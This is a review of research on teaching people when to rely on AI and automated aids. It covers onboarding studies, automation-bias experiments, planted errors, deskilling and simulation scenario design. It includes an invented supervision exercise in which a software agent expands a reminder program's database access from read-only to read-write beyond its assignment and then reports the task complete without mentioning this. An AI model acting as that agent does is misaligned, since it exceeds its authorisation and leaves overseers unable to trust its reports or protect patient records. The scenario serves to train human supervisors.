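*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version of Mozannar's method. A program called IntegrAI finds groups of similar cases, called regions, and a language model describes them in words, so the method no longer depends on learners to write the lesson.

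The program needs past cases with the correct answers, the AI's answers, people's unaided answers and a record of when people chose to use the AI. It converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases are close together. It then searches for a region where a single rule, to use the AI or to ignore it, would improve most on what people already do. The region must not be too small or too large, and the rule should be right for most of the cases in it. The program adds more regions one at a time, as in the earlier method.

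To describe a region, the language model compares 15 cases from inside it with five from outside. The program then looks for an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly. The language model revises its description to account for them, and the process repeats. In one example, the model first described a set of road images as showing a highway at night in various kinds of weather. The program found a similar image of a busy city street from outside the region, and the model eventually added to the description that the highway had little traffic.

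In training, users try a case from each region and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then read the region's description and rule, see how accurate people and the AI are there, and can look through more cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons for the cases they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this training on two tasks. In one, participants judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, and could see an image-recognition system's prediction. In the other, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark with advice from GPT-3.5 (an early ChatGPT model) and a one-sentence explanation of each answer. Each group had about 50 participants.

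| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, without the lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042, corrected for multiple comparisons). Participants without the lessons had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy, so general information about the system can't explain the gain. The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions.

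The evidence is weaker that the new way of finding regions produced the gain on traffic lights. Another group practised with feedback on regions from an older program, without descriptions, and reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

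They also displayed the relevant rule next to the AI's answer during the test, but this did not add to the benefit of the lessons on either task. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who saw the rules without taking the lessons scored 69.8%, about 5 points lower than those who had neither, though the difference was not significant after correction.

### Why the lessons helped on only one task

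People had more room to improve how they relied on the AI in the traffic-light task than on the multiple-choice questions. In the traffic-light task, people who had the AI's help but no lessons did slightly worse than either people or the AI alone, so they were probably using its advice badly. On the multiple-choice questions, people with the AI already did better than either alone. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations helped because some included a statement that the model could not answer the question, which gave users a reason to doubt that particular answer.

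The gap in ability between the user and the AI also matters, because ignoring the AI improves accuracy only where the user is more likely to be right. People and the AI were about equally good at finding traffic lights, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. On the multiple-choice questions, someone who is right 53% of the time should ignore GPT-3.5 only on subjects where its accuracy is below 53%. A user who correctly suspects an error may still not know the right answer.

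Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other causes. They began by checking whether GPT-3.5's errors formed any pattern worth teaching, using two measures for a group of questions:

- **Coverage** is the number of errors in the group divided by all the errors the model makes.
- **Error ratio** is the number of errors in the group divided by the number of correct answers in it.

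Suppose a tool makes 50 errors, 20 of them on a group of 60 scans showing small bleeds from the new scanner. It gets the other 40 scans in that group right. The group's coverage is 20 ÷ 50 = 40%, and its error ratio is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A lesson with low coverage prevents few mistakes, while one with a low error ratio warns people about many correct answers.

Stringham and colleagues considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. All five mathematics subjects they examined in MMLU met this standard for GPT-3.5, as did two health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of the model's errors on health. A lack of patterns therefore does not explain why the lessons failed. But there may be less to teach about more accurate models. On a set of school mathematics problems, five groups met the standard for GPT-3.5 and only one for the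 newer GPT-4o.

They then tested whether programs could find these known patterns, and rated the descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). IntegrAI averaged 2.4 on mathematics and 2.7 on health. Giving GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common scored higher, at 4.5 and 3.5. They say even a description rated 3 often leaves out something important, so poor descriptions may have made the lessons less useful. But the descriptions in the 2023 experiment may have been better than these ratings suggest, because the program there was also given the subject of each question, which it had to discover in Stringham's test.

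Stringham and colleagues also doubted that the accuracy of final answers was the right measure. They gave 20 people questions and lessons from the 2023 experiment but asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when it would fail. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, since everyone received the lessons and answered the same questions before and after. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends after a pilot with online workers produced many careless or confused answers.

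The improvement was also uneven. Correct predictions rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. The participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. A trainer who looked only at the average would miss that the lessons had made people worse at judging the AI on some subjects.

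If the lessons do help people predict errors, any improvement in outcomes depends on what else people can do when they doubt an answer. Participants in the multiple-choice experiment had to choose an answer themselves, but a physician who knows that a tool is weak on a certain kind of scan can ask a radiologist.

### Learning the task with the AI's help

Mozannar's selection method assumes that users' own skill stays the same. That may be reasonable for an experienced radiologist, but a trainee is learning both to read scans and to judge when to trust the tool. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans.

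In the first of two experiments, 336 trainees attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, chosen at random, the workshop included the output of an AI system: an outline around the suspicious nodule, the probability that it was malignant, and seven features such as its volume and location. All the trainees then diagnosed 30 new scans, half of them with the AI's help and half without. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly.

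Among trainees who had the AI's help with the new scans, those who had also seen its output in the workshop were right 81.3% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the others. They were also better at telling good advice from bad:

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 77.2% | 33.3% | 43.9 points |
| Workshop with AI | 84.5% | 34.5% | 50.0 points |

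Their discernment (d′) rose from about 1.18 to 1.41. The whole gain came from following correct advice more often, since the two groups rejected wrong advice at about the same rate.

He and colleagues report that the AI-trained group did reject wrong advice more often (81.2% against 70.5%) under a stricter cutoff, which counted the AI as calling a nodule malignant only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. This is weak evidence of better judgement. The reported statistics imply that the stricter cutoff raised the number of AI errors from 5 to 13. The additional errors were malignant nodules that the AI had given a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw a probability of 80% for one of these nodules and diagnosed cancer would count as having rejected wrong advice, although she may have been following the AI.

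The trainees may also have followed more correct advice because they had become better at diagnosis. A trainee who reads a scan correctly will agree with correct advice whatever she thinks of the AI. Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop scored 71.0% on the new scans, compared with 67.8% for those who never had it. Asking trainees for a diagnosis before showing them the advice, as the reliance ratios require, would have helped separate the two explanations.

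In the second experiment, with another 240 trainees, a workshop that showed only the nodule and the probability of cancer still improved later unaided diagnosis, from 77.8% to 82.4%. Trainees who had an ordinary workshop but full AI help with the first 15 scans scored 87.7% on the next 15 without help. He and colleagues suggest that people can learn from an AI's answers if they can see the evidence and have a reason to think about it. Trainees in these experiments could still see the scan, and the top 3% won a cash prize. The results may not apply to people who can copy a chatbot's answer without reading the material behind it.

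Learning from the same AI can also lead colleagues to make the same errors. He and colleagues calculated how accurate groups of three trainees would be if they decided by majority vote. Groups who had seen the AI only in the workshop would be right 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their errors had been independent. This 6.4-point shortfall was larger than the 5.1-point shortfall for groups who had never had the AI, although the AI-trained groups were more accurate overall. A hospital that relies on second opinions to catch errors may therefore benefit from having its physicians learn from different cases.

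## Practice on AI errors, before and during use

Trainees who study selected examples are already alert to errors because they know they are there to learn about the AI's mistakes. At work, errors appear without warning among correct answers. Some trainers therefore have users work with the system as usual, include a wrong answer without warning, and let them know afterwards whether they caught it. Trainers can do this before people start using a system, or later by planting known errors (seeded errors) in their real work.

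### Being told and being misled

When a tool is usually right, a physician's daily experience soon seems to contradict the warning that it can fail. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes how this can lead to something like learned carelessness. Each correct answer raises the physician's trust, so she puts less effort into checking the next one. Nothing bad follows, so she is rewarded for saving effort and checks even less. Finding out about an error interrupts this cycle, because she then knows of a case where skipping the check had a bad result.

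In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) show that a warning can give little protection. They asked 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine the patient should not have. The researchers told the students that the software's alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check with a built-in drug reference.

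Students working without alerts missed the harmful medicine in 49% of cases. When the software should have raised an alert but did not, they missed it in 78%. When it raised a false alert about a safe medicine, they withheld that medicine in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when working without alerts. All the students had received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. But despite the instruction to double-check, they made more mistakes when the software was wrong than when they worked without alerts.

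### A simulated life-support system

Most of the evidence on users' experience of failures comes from psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Their participants, mainly engineering students, supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure and other values within limits until a fault occurred, such as a blocked valve or a failed sensor. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair.

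Participants could accept the diagnosis at once or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers knew what each person had looked at. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. These extra tasks gave them a reason to spend less effort on checking.

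*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarises the first experiment on training, which Bahner and Manzey had run with Hüper. During training, one group of the 24 participants saw a diagnostic aid make a few wrong diagnoses, and the other group was only told that the aid could fail. In the test that followed, the first group opened more of the readings they needed to verify the aid's advice. Experiencing the errors reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

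The test included a wrong diagnosis, and the participants who accepted it tended to be those who had checked least. Reichenbach and colleagues report that between 20% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in this experiment and two similar ones. Up to half of those participants had opened every reading needed to recognize the error.

In the first experiment, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no faults. Bahner and colleagues therefore ran the reverse experiment with another 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. In one group's training, the aid overlooked two of the ten faults and diagnosed the rest correctly. The other group's aid made no mistakes in training, though both groups were told that it might. In the 100-minute test, the aid overlooked two faults and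 then gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Only told about failures | Also met overlooked faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault that the aid overlooked | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault that the aid overlooked | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

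People who had seen the alarm miss faults became better at noticing the faults it missed, but they were just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They seem to have treated the alarm, which had failed them, as separate from the diagnosis.

The third row matters most for deciding when to train. After missing one fault in the test, the group that had only heard a warning did almost as well as the trained group. They learned about as much from a single failure in use as the others had learned from training. In a hospital, missing a bleed would have harmed a patient, which is a good reason to train physicians beforehand. However, the percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people.

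### One early failure in a long session

Reichenbach and colleagues had the aid fail during the work session instead of during training. Their 88 students first learned to find and repair faults by hand, and had to pass a test to take part. The researchers then introduced the aid and warned everyone to cross-check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then worked correctly for either 5 or 20 faults before giving another wrong diagnosis. The other students saw only that last wrong diagnosis.

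Nine of the 44 students who had not encountered an early failure by the aid accepted its final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The difference was statistically significant but rests on only 11 mistakes. Among students who worked the full two hours, those who had encountered an early failure opened 97% of the relevant readings before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. This gap didn't shrink over the session, even though the early-failure group's trust in the aid partly recovered. A two-hour session can't show whether the gap would last through a year of hospital shifts.

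The researchers asked students right after the final error how they came to accept it. Six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in, and the fifth apparently saw the contradiction and discounted it. More checking would not have helped these five. A trainer would have to give them practice in comparing the readings with the diagnosis, for instance by asking them which reading would rule the diagnosis out before they open it.

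### Why other researchers report little success

Lyell and colleagues write that attempts to counter automation bias, including the first Berlin experiment, have had little success. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, goes further and concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Both judgements seem to conflict with a fall from 20% to 5%.

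Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In the first Berlin experiment, people checked more, but a hospital wants fewer wrong decisions. Checking more reduces them only if users understand what they see. Preventing a bias is also a higher standard than reducing it, and in every Berlin experiment some participants still accepted wrong advice.

The participants also differed in how well they could do the task alone. The Berlin students had spent hours diagnosing faults by hand, while Lyell's medical students missed about half of the harmful medicines even when they knew no software was checking. As with the multiple-choice questions in the previous section, suspicion alone would not have given the medical students the right answer.

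### A debugging exercise that lowered reliance

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had people look for faults in an AI system, much as a programmer looks for bugs, hoping this would teach them when to rely on it. The 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the same task that Lai and colleagues used for their tutorials. They judged a batch of ten reviews, did eight practice tasks and then judged another batch of ten. For each review in the two batches, they answered before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. The AI was right about eight of the ten reviews in each batch, but participants did not know this.

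Three groups practised by debugging the AI's predictions for eight reviews. For each review, they saw the prediction, with ten words coloured to show how each had influenced it. They corrected any colours they disagreed with and said whether the prediction was right, then received feedback on both. The AI was wrong in half of these tasks. One group saw the reviews in random order, one began with those that showed the AI's strengths, and one began with those that showed its weaknesses. A fourth group judged the same reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

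| | All debugging groups, before | After | Weaknesses first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

The exercise did not help people tell good advice from bad. Before the exercise, the debugging groups adopted correct advice that contradicted them 38% of the time and wrong advice 36% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. Afterwards they adopted correct advice less often (30%) and wrong advice slightly more often (39%). The figures for wrong advice are unreliable because each batch contained only two wrong predictions.

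He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses first gave people a bad impression of it, which made them underestimate the AI and rely on it less. Their data only weakly support this explanation. Participants who began with the weaknesses estimated that the AI had been right about 6.0 of the ten reviews before the exercise and 5.6 after it. Among those who began with the strengths, the estimate rose from 5.9 to 6.1. The AI had actually been right about 8, so most of the underestimation was present before the exercise.

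Changes in reliance also did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that did no debugging. Some of the decline may reflect tiredness, because participants took an average of 51 minutes to complete a study expected to last 30. The safest conclusion is that the exercise failed to improve reliance. The order of the tasks may matter, but this experiment does not show that it does.

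In the Berlin experiments, a student who doubted the spacecraft's aid could open a few readings and find out whether it was right. Someone who doubts an AI's verdict on a hotel review has no readings to check and must rely on their own judgement, which is usually worse than the AI's.

### How many errors, of what kind and in what order

A few errors may be enough to change how users behave. One wrong diagnosis changed the Berlin students' behaviour for two hours. The debugging exercise, by contrast, showed participants four errors in eight tasks, when the AI's real error rate was one in five. A trainer who has to show errors more often than they occur should give the true rate and say that the session exaggerates it. A longer run of ordinary cases afterwards would let users see how often the system is right.

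The kind of error matters more than the number, judging by the two Berlin experiments that had opposite results. Users need to see at least one failure of each function they will rely on. For the head-scan tool, that means an all-clear on a scan with a bleed, a highlighted region with nothing in it, and a correctly detected bleed with a misleading probability. A physician who has practised only on false highlights may carefully check every highlight but still not look at scans the tool has left unmarked. People who use a chatbot to summarise documents would need practice on summaries that leave out something important and on summaries that invent something.

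The evidence weakly favours letting people see the system work well before they see it fail. In Reichenbach's experiment, the failure came at the start of the session, but after a practice trial in which the aid was always right. Trainers can combine this order with the balanced sets of cases from the previous section. Whatever the order, users should learn the correct answer soon after each error.

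### Planting errors in live work

The benefit of practicing before use fades, and users of a reliable system see few errors to practice on. Airport screeners have the same problem, since they may inspect luggage for years without seeing a bomb. Many X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a fake image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.

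The screener does not know which bags contain an inserted image, so she responds to one as she would to a real threat, usually by pressing a button. After each bag with an inserted image, a message tells her whether she spotted it or missed it. The software then removes the image so that she can inspect the real bag, which might also contain a real threat. It records each hit and miss, and supervisors can use these results to decide who needs more practice and on which kinds of object.

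AI-assisted work would need a different kind of plant, because the user has to catch a mistake by the AI.

| Step | Airport screening | Reading head scans with an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | False weapon in the image of a real bag | Wrong AI result on a scan with a confirmed diagnosis |
| Response | Screener reports a threat or clears the bag | Physician accepts or overrules the result |
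| Feedback | Message says that the image was false | Message gives the correct result and points to the evidence on the scan |
| Removal | Image disappears and the screener rechecks the bag | Software withdraws the result before anyone can act on it |
| Record | Planted threats caught and missed | Planted errors caught and missed, and correct results rejected |

Removing a planted error before it causes harm is the hardest step. A false all-clear planted on a patient's scan is more dangerous than a fake weapon planted in a bag, because it hides a brain bleed. If the physician accepts the all-clear and the correction arrives late, she may already have sent the patient home. The safest method is to add an archived scan to her list of cases under an invented name, so that no treatment depends on her answer. The hospital must also mark the case as fake in its other systems, or a nurse may look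 for the patient and the billing office may send an invoice.

Trainers could safely plant an error in a current patient's scan results only if a specialist had already read the scan and the software blocked any discharge or prescription until it had shown the correction. Even then, a software fault could harm someone, and archived cases offer most of the same practice. Planted errors are easier to use safely with programmers who review a coding agent's work. A trainer can plant a bug in a separate copy of the code and set the system to block merging it into the product. An automatic check should confirm afterwards that the bug is gone, since a busy reviewer may forget to remove it.

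Planted errors also change what users believe about the system. Suppose the tool is wrong on one of every 200 scans and the hospital plants errors in another four. The physician sees five times as many errors as the tool makes, and may come to trust it too little. The hospital should therefore regularly show her the tool's error rate without the planted cases. Staff should know that the hospital plants errors, but they must treat every error as real until the software identifies it as planted. Otherwise, someone who notices a genuine mistake may assume it is a test and wait for the software to confirm that.

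As in a trial of training, the record has to include correct results that the physician rejected. It is a poor basis for ranking people, because a physician who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The planted errors in the Lahore trials showed how physicians behave on written cases in a study. Reichenbach's experiment is closer to practice during use, because the early error came during the work and made a later one easier to catch, but it does not show what happens when people meet such errors every week for years.

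### When users lose the skill to spot the error

Users can catch an error, planted or real, only while they can still do the task themselves. A physician who lets a tool find every bleed gets little practice finding them, and after some years may not recognise one the tool missed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study that compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. The detection rate in these examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

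A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth, and so searched less actively when it was off. They could perhaps correct that habit in a day. Sánchez treats the result as a signal for further research, because a single study of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

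In a laboratory experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids they compared. This suggests that deployers should worry more about systems that take over the whole task than about those that leave part of it to the user.

O'Keeffe (2026) argues in *The digital scalpel* that surgical training must actively preserve the ability to operate without AI, because software fails and networks go down. He offers no new data, but he notes that researchers have tested AI systems that identify anatomy during gallbladder surgery mostly on uninflamed organs, where a good surgeon needs little help. The systems are most likely to fail on inflamed and scarred organs. Unaided practice should therefore include hard cases, where the user may have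 to manage without the AI or overrule it.

Switching the AI off for some patients would provide this practice, but those patients would lose the benefit of the tool. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a doctor in a similar clinic did 10 of every 100 examinations without it, she would on average find adenomas in one or two fewer patients. With scans, physicians can instead record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result, so they practise on every case and the patient still benefits from the tool. This is harder in colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to examine the bowel twice, so practising on recorded examinations with known findings may be better.

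No study discussed here shows how often people need such practice. A hospital could find out for its own staff by testing them without AI every few months, on new cases of similar difficulty, and arranging refresher practice when their results begin to fall. It also needs to test them before it introduces the tool, to have a baseline.

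## Simulations and scenario design

In an exercise with archived scans, a physician makes one judgement about one result. At work, she makes that judgement while the waiting room fills up, a nurse needs an answer about another patient and her own patient wants to go home, and then she has to act on it. A simulation recreates enough of these circumstances for her to practise both making the judgement and acting on it.

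The trainer can set a time limit and add competing tasks, as the Berlin psychologists did to give their students a reason to check less. The trainer can also let a bad decision run its course without harming anyone. If the physician discharges a simulated patient with a missed bleed, the patient can come back unconscious an hour later. The physician has to make the decision herself, because the people playing the nurse and the patient wait for her instructions. She also has to act on a decision to overrule the tool, which may mean waking a radiologist at three in the morning, whereas in a classroom she could easily just say she would overrule it.

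### Building a scenario around events

A trainee could spend an afternoon in a realistic simulated emergency department without meeting a case that calls for the skill she lacks. *Promoting Teamwork* (Rosen, Salas and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that prevents this, called the event-based approach to training. Trainers had already used it in aviation and the military. The trainer names a skill, breaks it down into observable behaviour, writes events that demand this behaviour and lists the acceptable responses to each event. During the exercise, the trainer watches for these responses, then goes through them in a debriefing.

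One example scenario teaches junior emergency physicians to lead a team. A man visiting a patient collapses, and a nurse starts shouting orders as the trainee arrives. The trainee should announce that he is in charge. The other staff, following a script, then stand at the bedside and wait for directions. Later, a technician gives chest compressions that are too shallow and far too slow, at 40 a minute, and the trainee should notice and correct him. An observer with a checklist marks whether each expected response occurred.

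Observers can agree more easily on yes-or-no items like these than on a mark out of ten for leadership. But Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a trainee in a complex job may meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about the whole job. A checklist should therefore also cover the final result. Hawley and colleagues add a step before the debriefing, in which the trainer works out why a response was missing. They also distinguish this kind of practice from "free play", in which trainees work through a scenario without close supervision or feedback and may learn little.

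In line-oriented flight training, which airlines developed in the 1970s, a crew flies an entire trip in a simulator, from the paperwork before departure to parking at the gate. The instructor plays the air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, but does not coach the pilots or stop the flight when they make a mistake. A scenario might begin with a failed generator, which the crew can manage, and then add bad weather at the destination. The crew has to decide whether to continue, turn back or land elsewhere, and more than one of these choices may be acceptable. The pilots deal with the consequences of their choice for the rest of the flight and discuss it afterwards with the instructor.

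Traditional simulator checks require less judgement from a crew. OPSGROUP's *Expect the unexpected* describes how pilots used to face the same list of emergencies repeatedly, such as a rejected take-off, and counted as competent if they flew each one within set limits. *Evidence based training (EBT)* outlines a newer approach that uses the events to develop broader abilities. If a crew flies a manoeuvre badly, the instructor looks for the root cause instead of just asking for a repeat.

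### A scenario for supervising a software agent

Trainers can use the same method for people who supervise software agents. In the following invented scenario, the trainee looks after a hospital's appointment software. The trainee practices checking whether an agent kept to its assignment before approving the agent's work.

**Situation.** The hospital's reminder program sends some patients two text messages for the same appointment, and the trainee has assigned an agent to fix this. The written assignment allows the agent to edit the program and run tests but forbids changes to any other system. The corrected program goes into use as soon as the trainee approves it.

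The trigger is the agent's report, which appears twenty minutes before the evening's messages are due: "Task complete. Duplicate reminders fixed. All 42 tests passed." All of this is true, but the 160-line log shows that one test failed at first because the reminder program could not write to the patient database. The agent then changed the program's access from "read only" to "read and write". The report leaves this out, and the change is already in effect, so a fault in the program could now alter patients' records.

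**Information and controls.** The trainee can open the assignment, the log, the test results, a list of changed files and the database's settings page. The list of files doesn't show the problem, because the access setting is not stored in a file. She can phone the database's owner, played by a trainer who is scripted to say that the reminder program has never needed to write to patient records. She can also pause the agent, reject its work, restore the old setting or let the old program send tonight's messages, although that program will again send a few patients two messages. While she decides, a colleague phones to ask whether the messages will go out on time, and another agent requests approval for a different task.

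| Event | Acceptable response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The report lists the task as complete | Opens the log before approving | 1 |
| The log shows the change of access | Identifies it as outside the assignment | 2 |
| | Pauses the agent and withholds approval | 2 |
| The settings page shows that the new access is active | Restores the old setting, or has the owner do it, and confirms the result | 2 |
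| The agent, once paused, gives the failed test as its reason | Asks the owner instead of treating the reason as permission | 1 |
| The colleague phones | Explains the problem and what will happen to tonight's messages | 1 |
| The old setting is back in place | Finds out whether the program altered any records in the meantime | 1 |

A trainee who approves the work while the program can still write to patient records fails, regardless of her score. One who rejects it without opening the log earns few points because the records remain exposed. Hawley and colleagues point out that several routes may lead to essentially the same outcome in jobs of this kind. A trainee who doesn't know how to change the setting but phones the owner at once should therefore get full marks for restoring it.

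The trainer should ask the debriefing questions before giving the score, while the trainee still remembers what she believed at the time:

- What did you take "complete" to mean, and what had you seen that supported it?
- When did you open the log, or why did you decide not to?
- How did you judge whether the change was within the assignment?
- What could have happened between the change and the moment you reversed it?
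- What did you tell your colleague, and what did you leave out?
- Did you need to know or do anything that the software did not allow?

Trainees with the same score may need different help. One who never opened the log needs more practice in checking. One who read the relevant line without realising that the program had no reason to write to the database needs to learn more about the system. One who saw the problem but thought she had no right to delay the messages needs to be told clearly what authority she has. If most trainees overlook the same line among 160, the hospital should alter how the software displays such changes rather than rely on more training.

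The exercise also needs a companion scenario in which the agent has done nothing wrong, so that nobody can get good marks by rejecting everything. The log might contain a change that looks alarming but that the assignment expressly allows. The best response would be to check the change and approve the work on time.

### What rote drills leave untrained

A trainee who has done this exercise knows to look for changed access settings. If every later exercise contains the same problem, she will get better at finding it and may learn little else. Training for crews of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system had this weakness before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

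American Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in that campaign, according to *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who investigated the incidents. In the first friendly-fire incident, the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The Americans followed its recommendation and fired in self-defence. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that both men aboard died.

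*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a precaution taken after this incident contributed to the next. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the units ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and the missile's own seeker homed in on a US Navy F-18.

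A scenario writer could have turned that combination of settings into an event in which crews gave a routine order in a simulator, watched a launcher fire and discussed why. The Army's board of inquiry found that their training instead emphasised "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues explain that the drills required a narrower and more predictable range of actions than combat does. Crews could master them without having to doubt a classification, look for evidence against it or decide what to do when the evidence conflicted.

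The Defense Science Board, a military advisory panel, recommended adding "unbriefed surprises" to Patriot training. Hawley and colleagues thought this inadequate by itself, because a surprise that stays in the programme becomes routine. Crews then regard it as an isolated fault that someone has already corrected, rather than as one example of many things that might go wrong. After 2003 the Army added incidents similar to the two in Iraq to the training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same sort of errors still occurred in tests of the system, particularly when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

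This is one expert's account, and he had been warning about automatic mode since 1992. There was no comparison group of crews trained with better scenarios. Training was also short. Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months, while an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and experience. The system's design and the commanders' trust in it contributed too. Hawley doubts that even well-trained people can reliably supervise a system that does almost everything by itself. The board of inquiry still recommended reprimanding the officer in the second incident for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unjustified because both crews had done what they were trained to do.

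The agent scenario needs variation for the same reason. In later versions, the agent might delete a file, email patients or report completing a step that it skipped. Some versions should also be ambiguous. For example, the assignment might allow "any change the tests require" while the database's owner doesn't answer the phone. The trainee can't know whether the change was permissible, so the trainer would assess whether she recognises this, chooses a reversible action and tells the right people. ITEC's *Training Trust* (2026), a conference talk summary, also calls for both ambiguity and complexity in training in AI-enabled operations, but it offers no evidence that this works.

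### Driving experiments

The most direct comparisons of simulated practice with learning by reading or watching come from research on driving. A conditionally automated car drives itself and lets the driver do something else, but signals the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Researchers usually measure takeover time, the time from this signal until the driver takes control.

Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018), in *Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers*, showed 60 drivers an introductory video and then trained them in one of three ways. One group read eight slides at their own pace, one practised in a mock-up of a car in front of a screen, and one practised with a virtual-reality headset and a racing wheel. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, randomly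 assigned 84 drivers to no training, a video, a virtual-reality course with a game controller, or a virtual-reality course with a steering wheel and pedals. All three kinds of training lasted about an hour and covered the same material.

Both experiments then tested everyone in a driving simulator. Ebnali's figures are for the first critical takeover, when a car ahead blocked the lane and drivers had ten seconds to respond.

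| Training | Takeover time, Sportillo and colleagues | Takeover time, Ebnali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.63 s |
| Slides | 5.15 s | – |
| Video | – | 3.72 s |
| Headset with game controller | – | 2.94 s |
| Headset with steering wheel | 3.16 s | 2.83 s |
| Mock-up of a car | 3.17 s | – |

Practice saved about two seconds compared with slides. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 60 metres in that time. The advantage probably comes from practising takeovers, since the headset and the mock-up gave almost identical results. Ebnali's two headset groups also knew more before the drive, scoring 63% and 66% on a 15-question test, compared with 46% for the video group and 32% for drivers without training.

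The other drivers had caught up in takeover time by the second critical takeover, as the Berlin students did after a single missed fault. But a driver's first takeover on a real road may be an emergency. Ebnali and colleagues also suggest periodic refreshers, since real emergencies are too rare to keep drivers in practice.

The results for driving errors were weaker. After taking over, drivers who had trained with a wheel and pedals held their lane more steadily than the other three groups, but this advantage did not last either. Training had no significant overall effect on how close drivers came to a collision. All of Sportillo's drivers responded to the requests, including those who had only read the slides.

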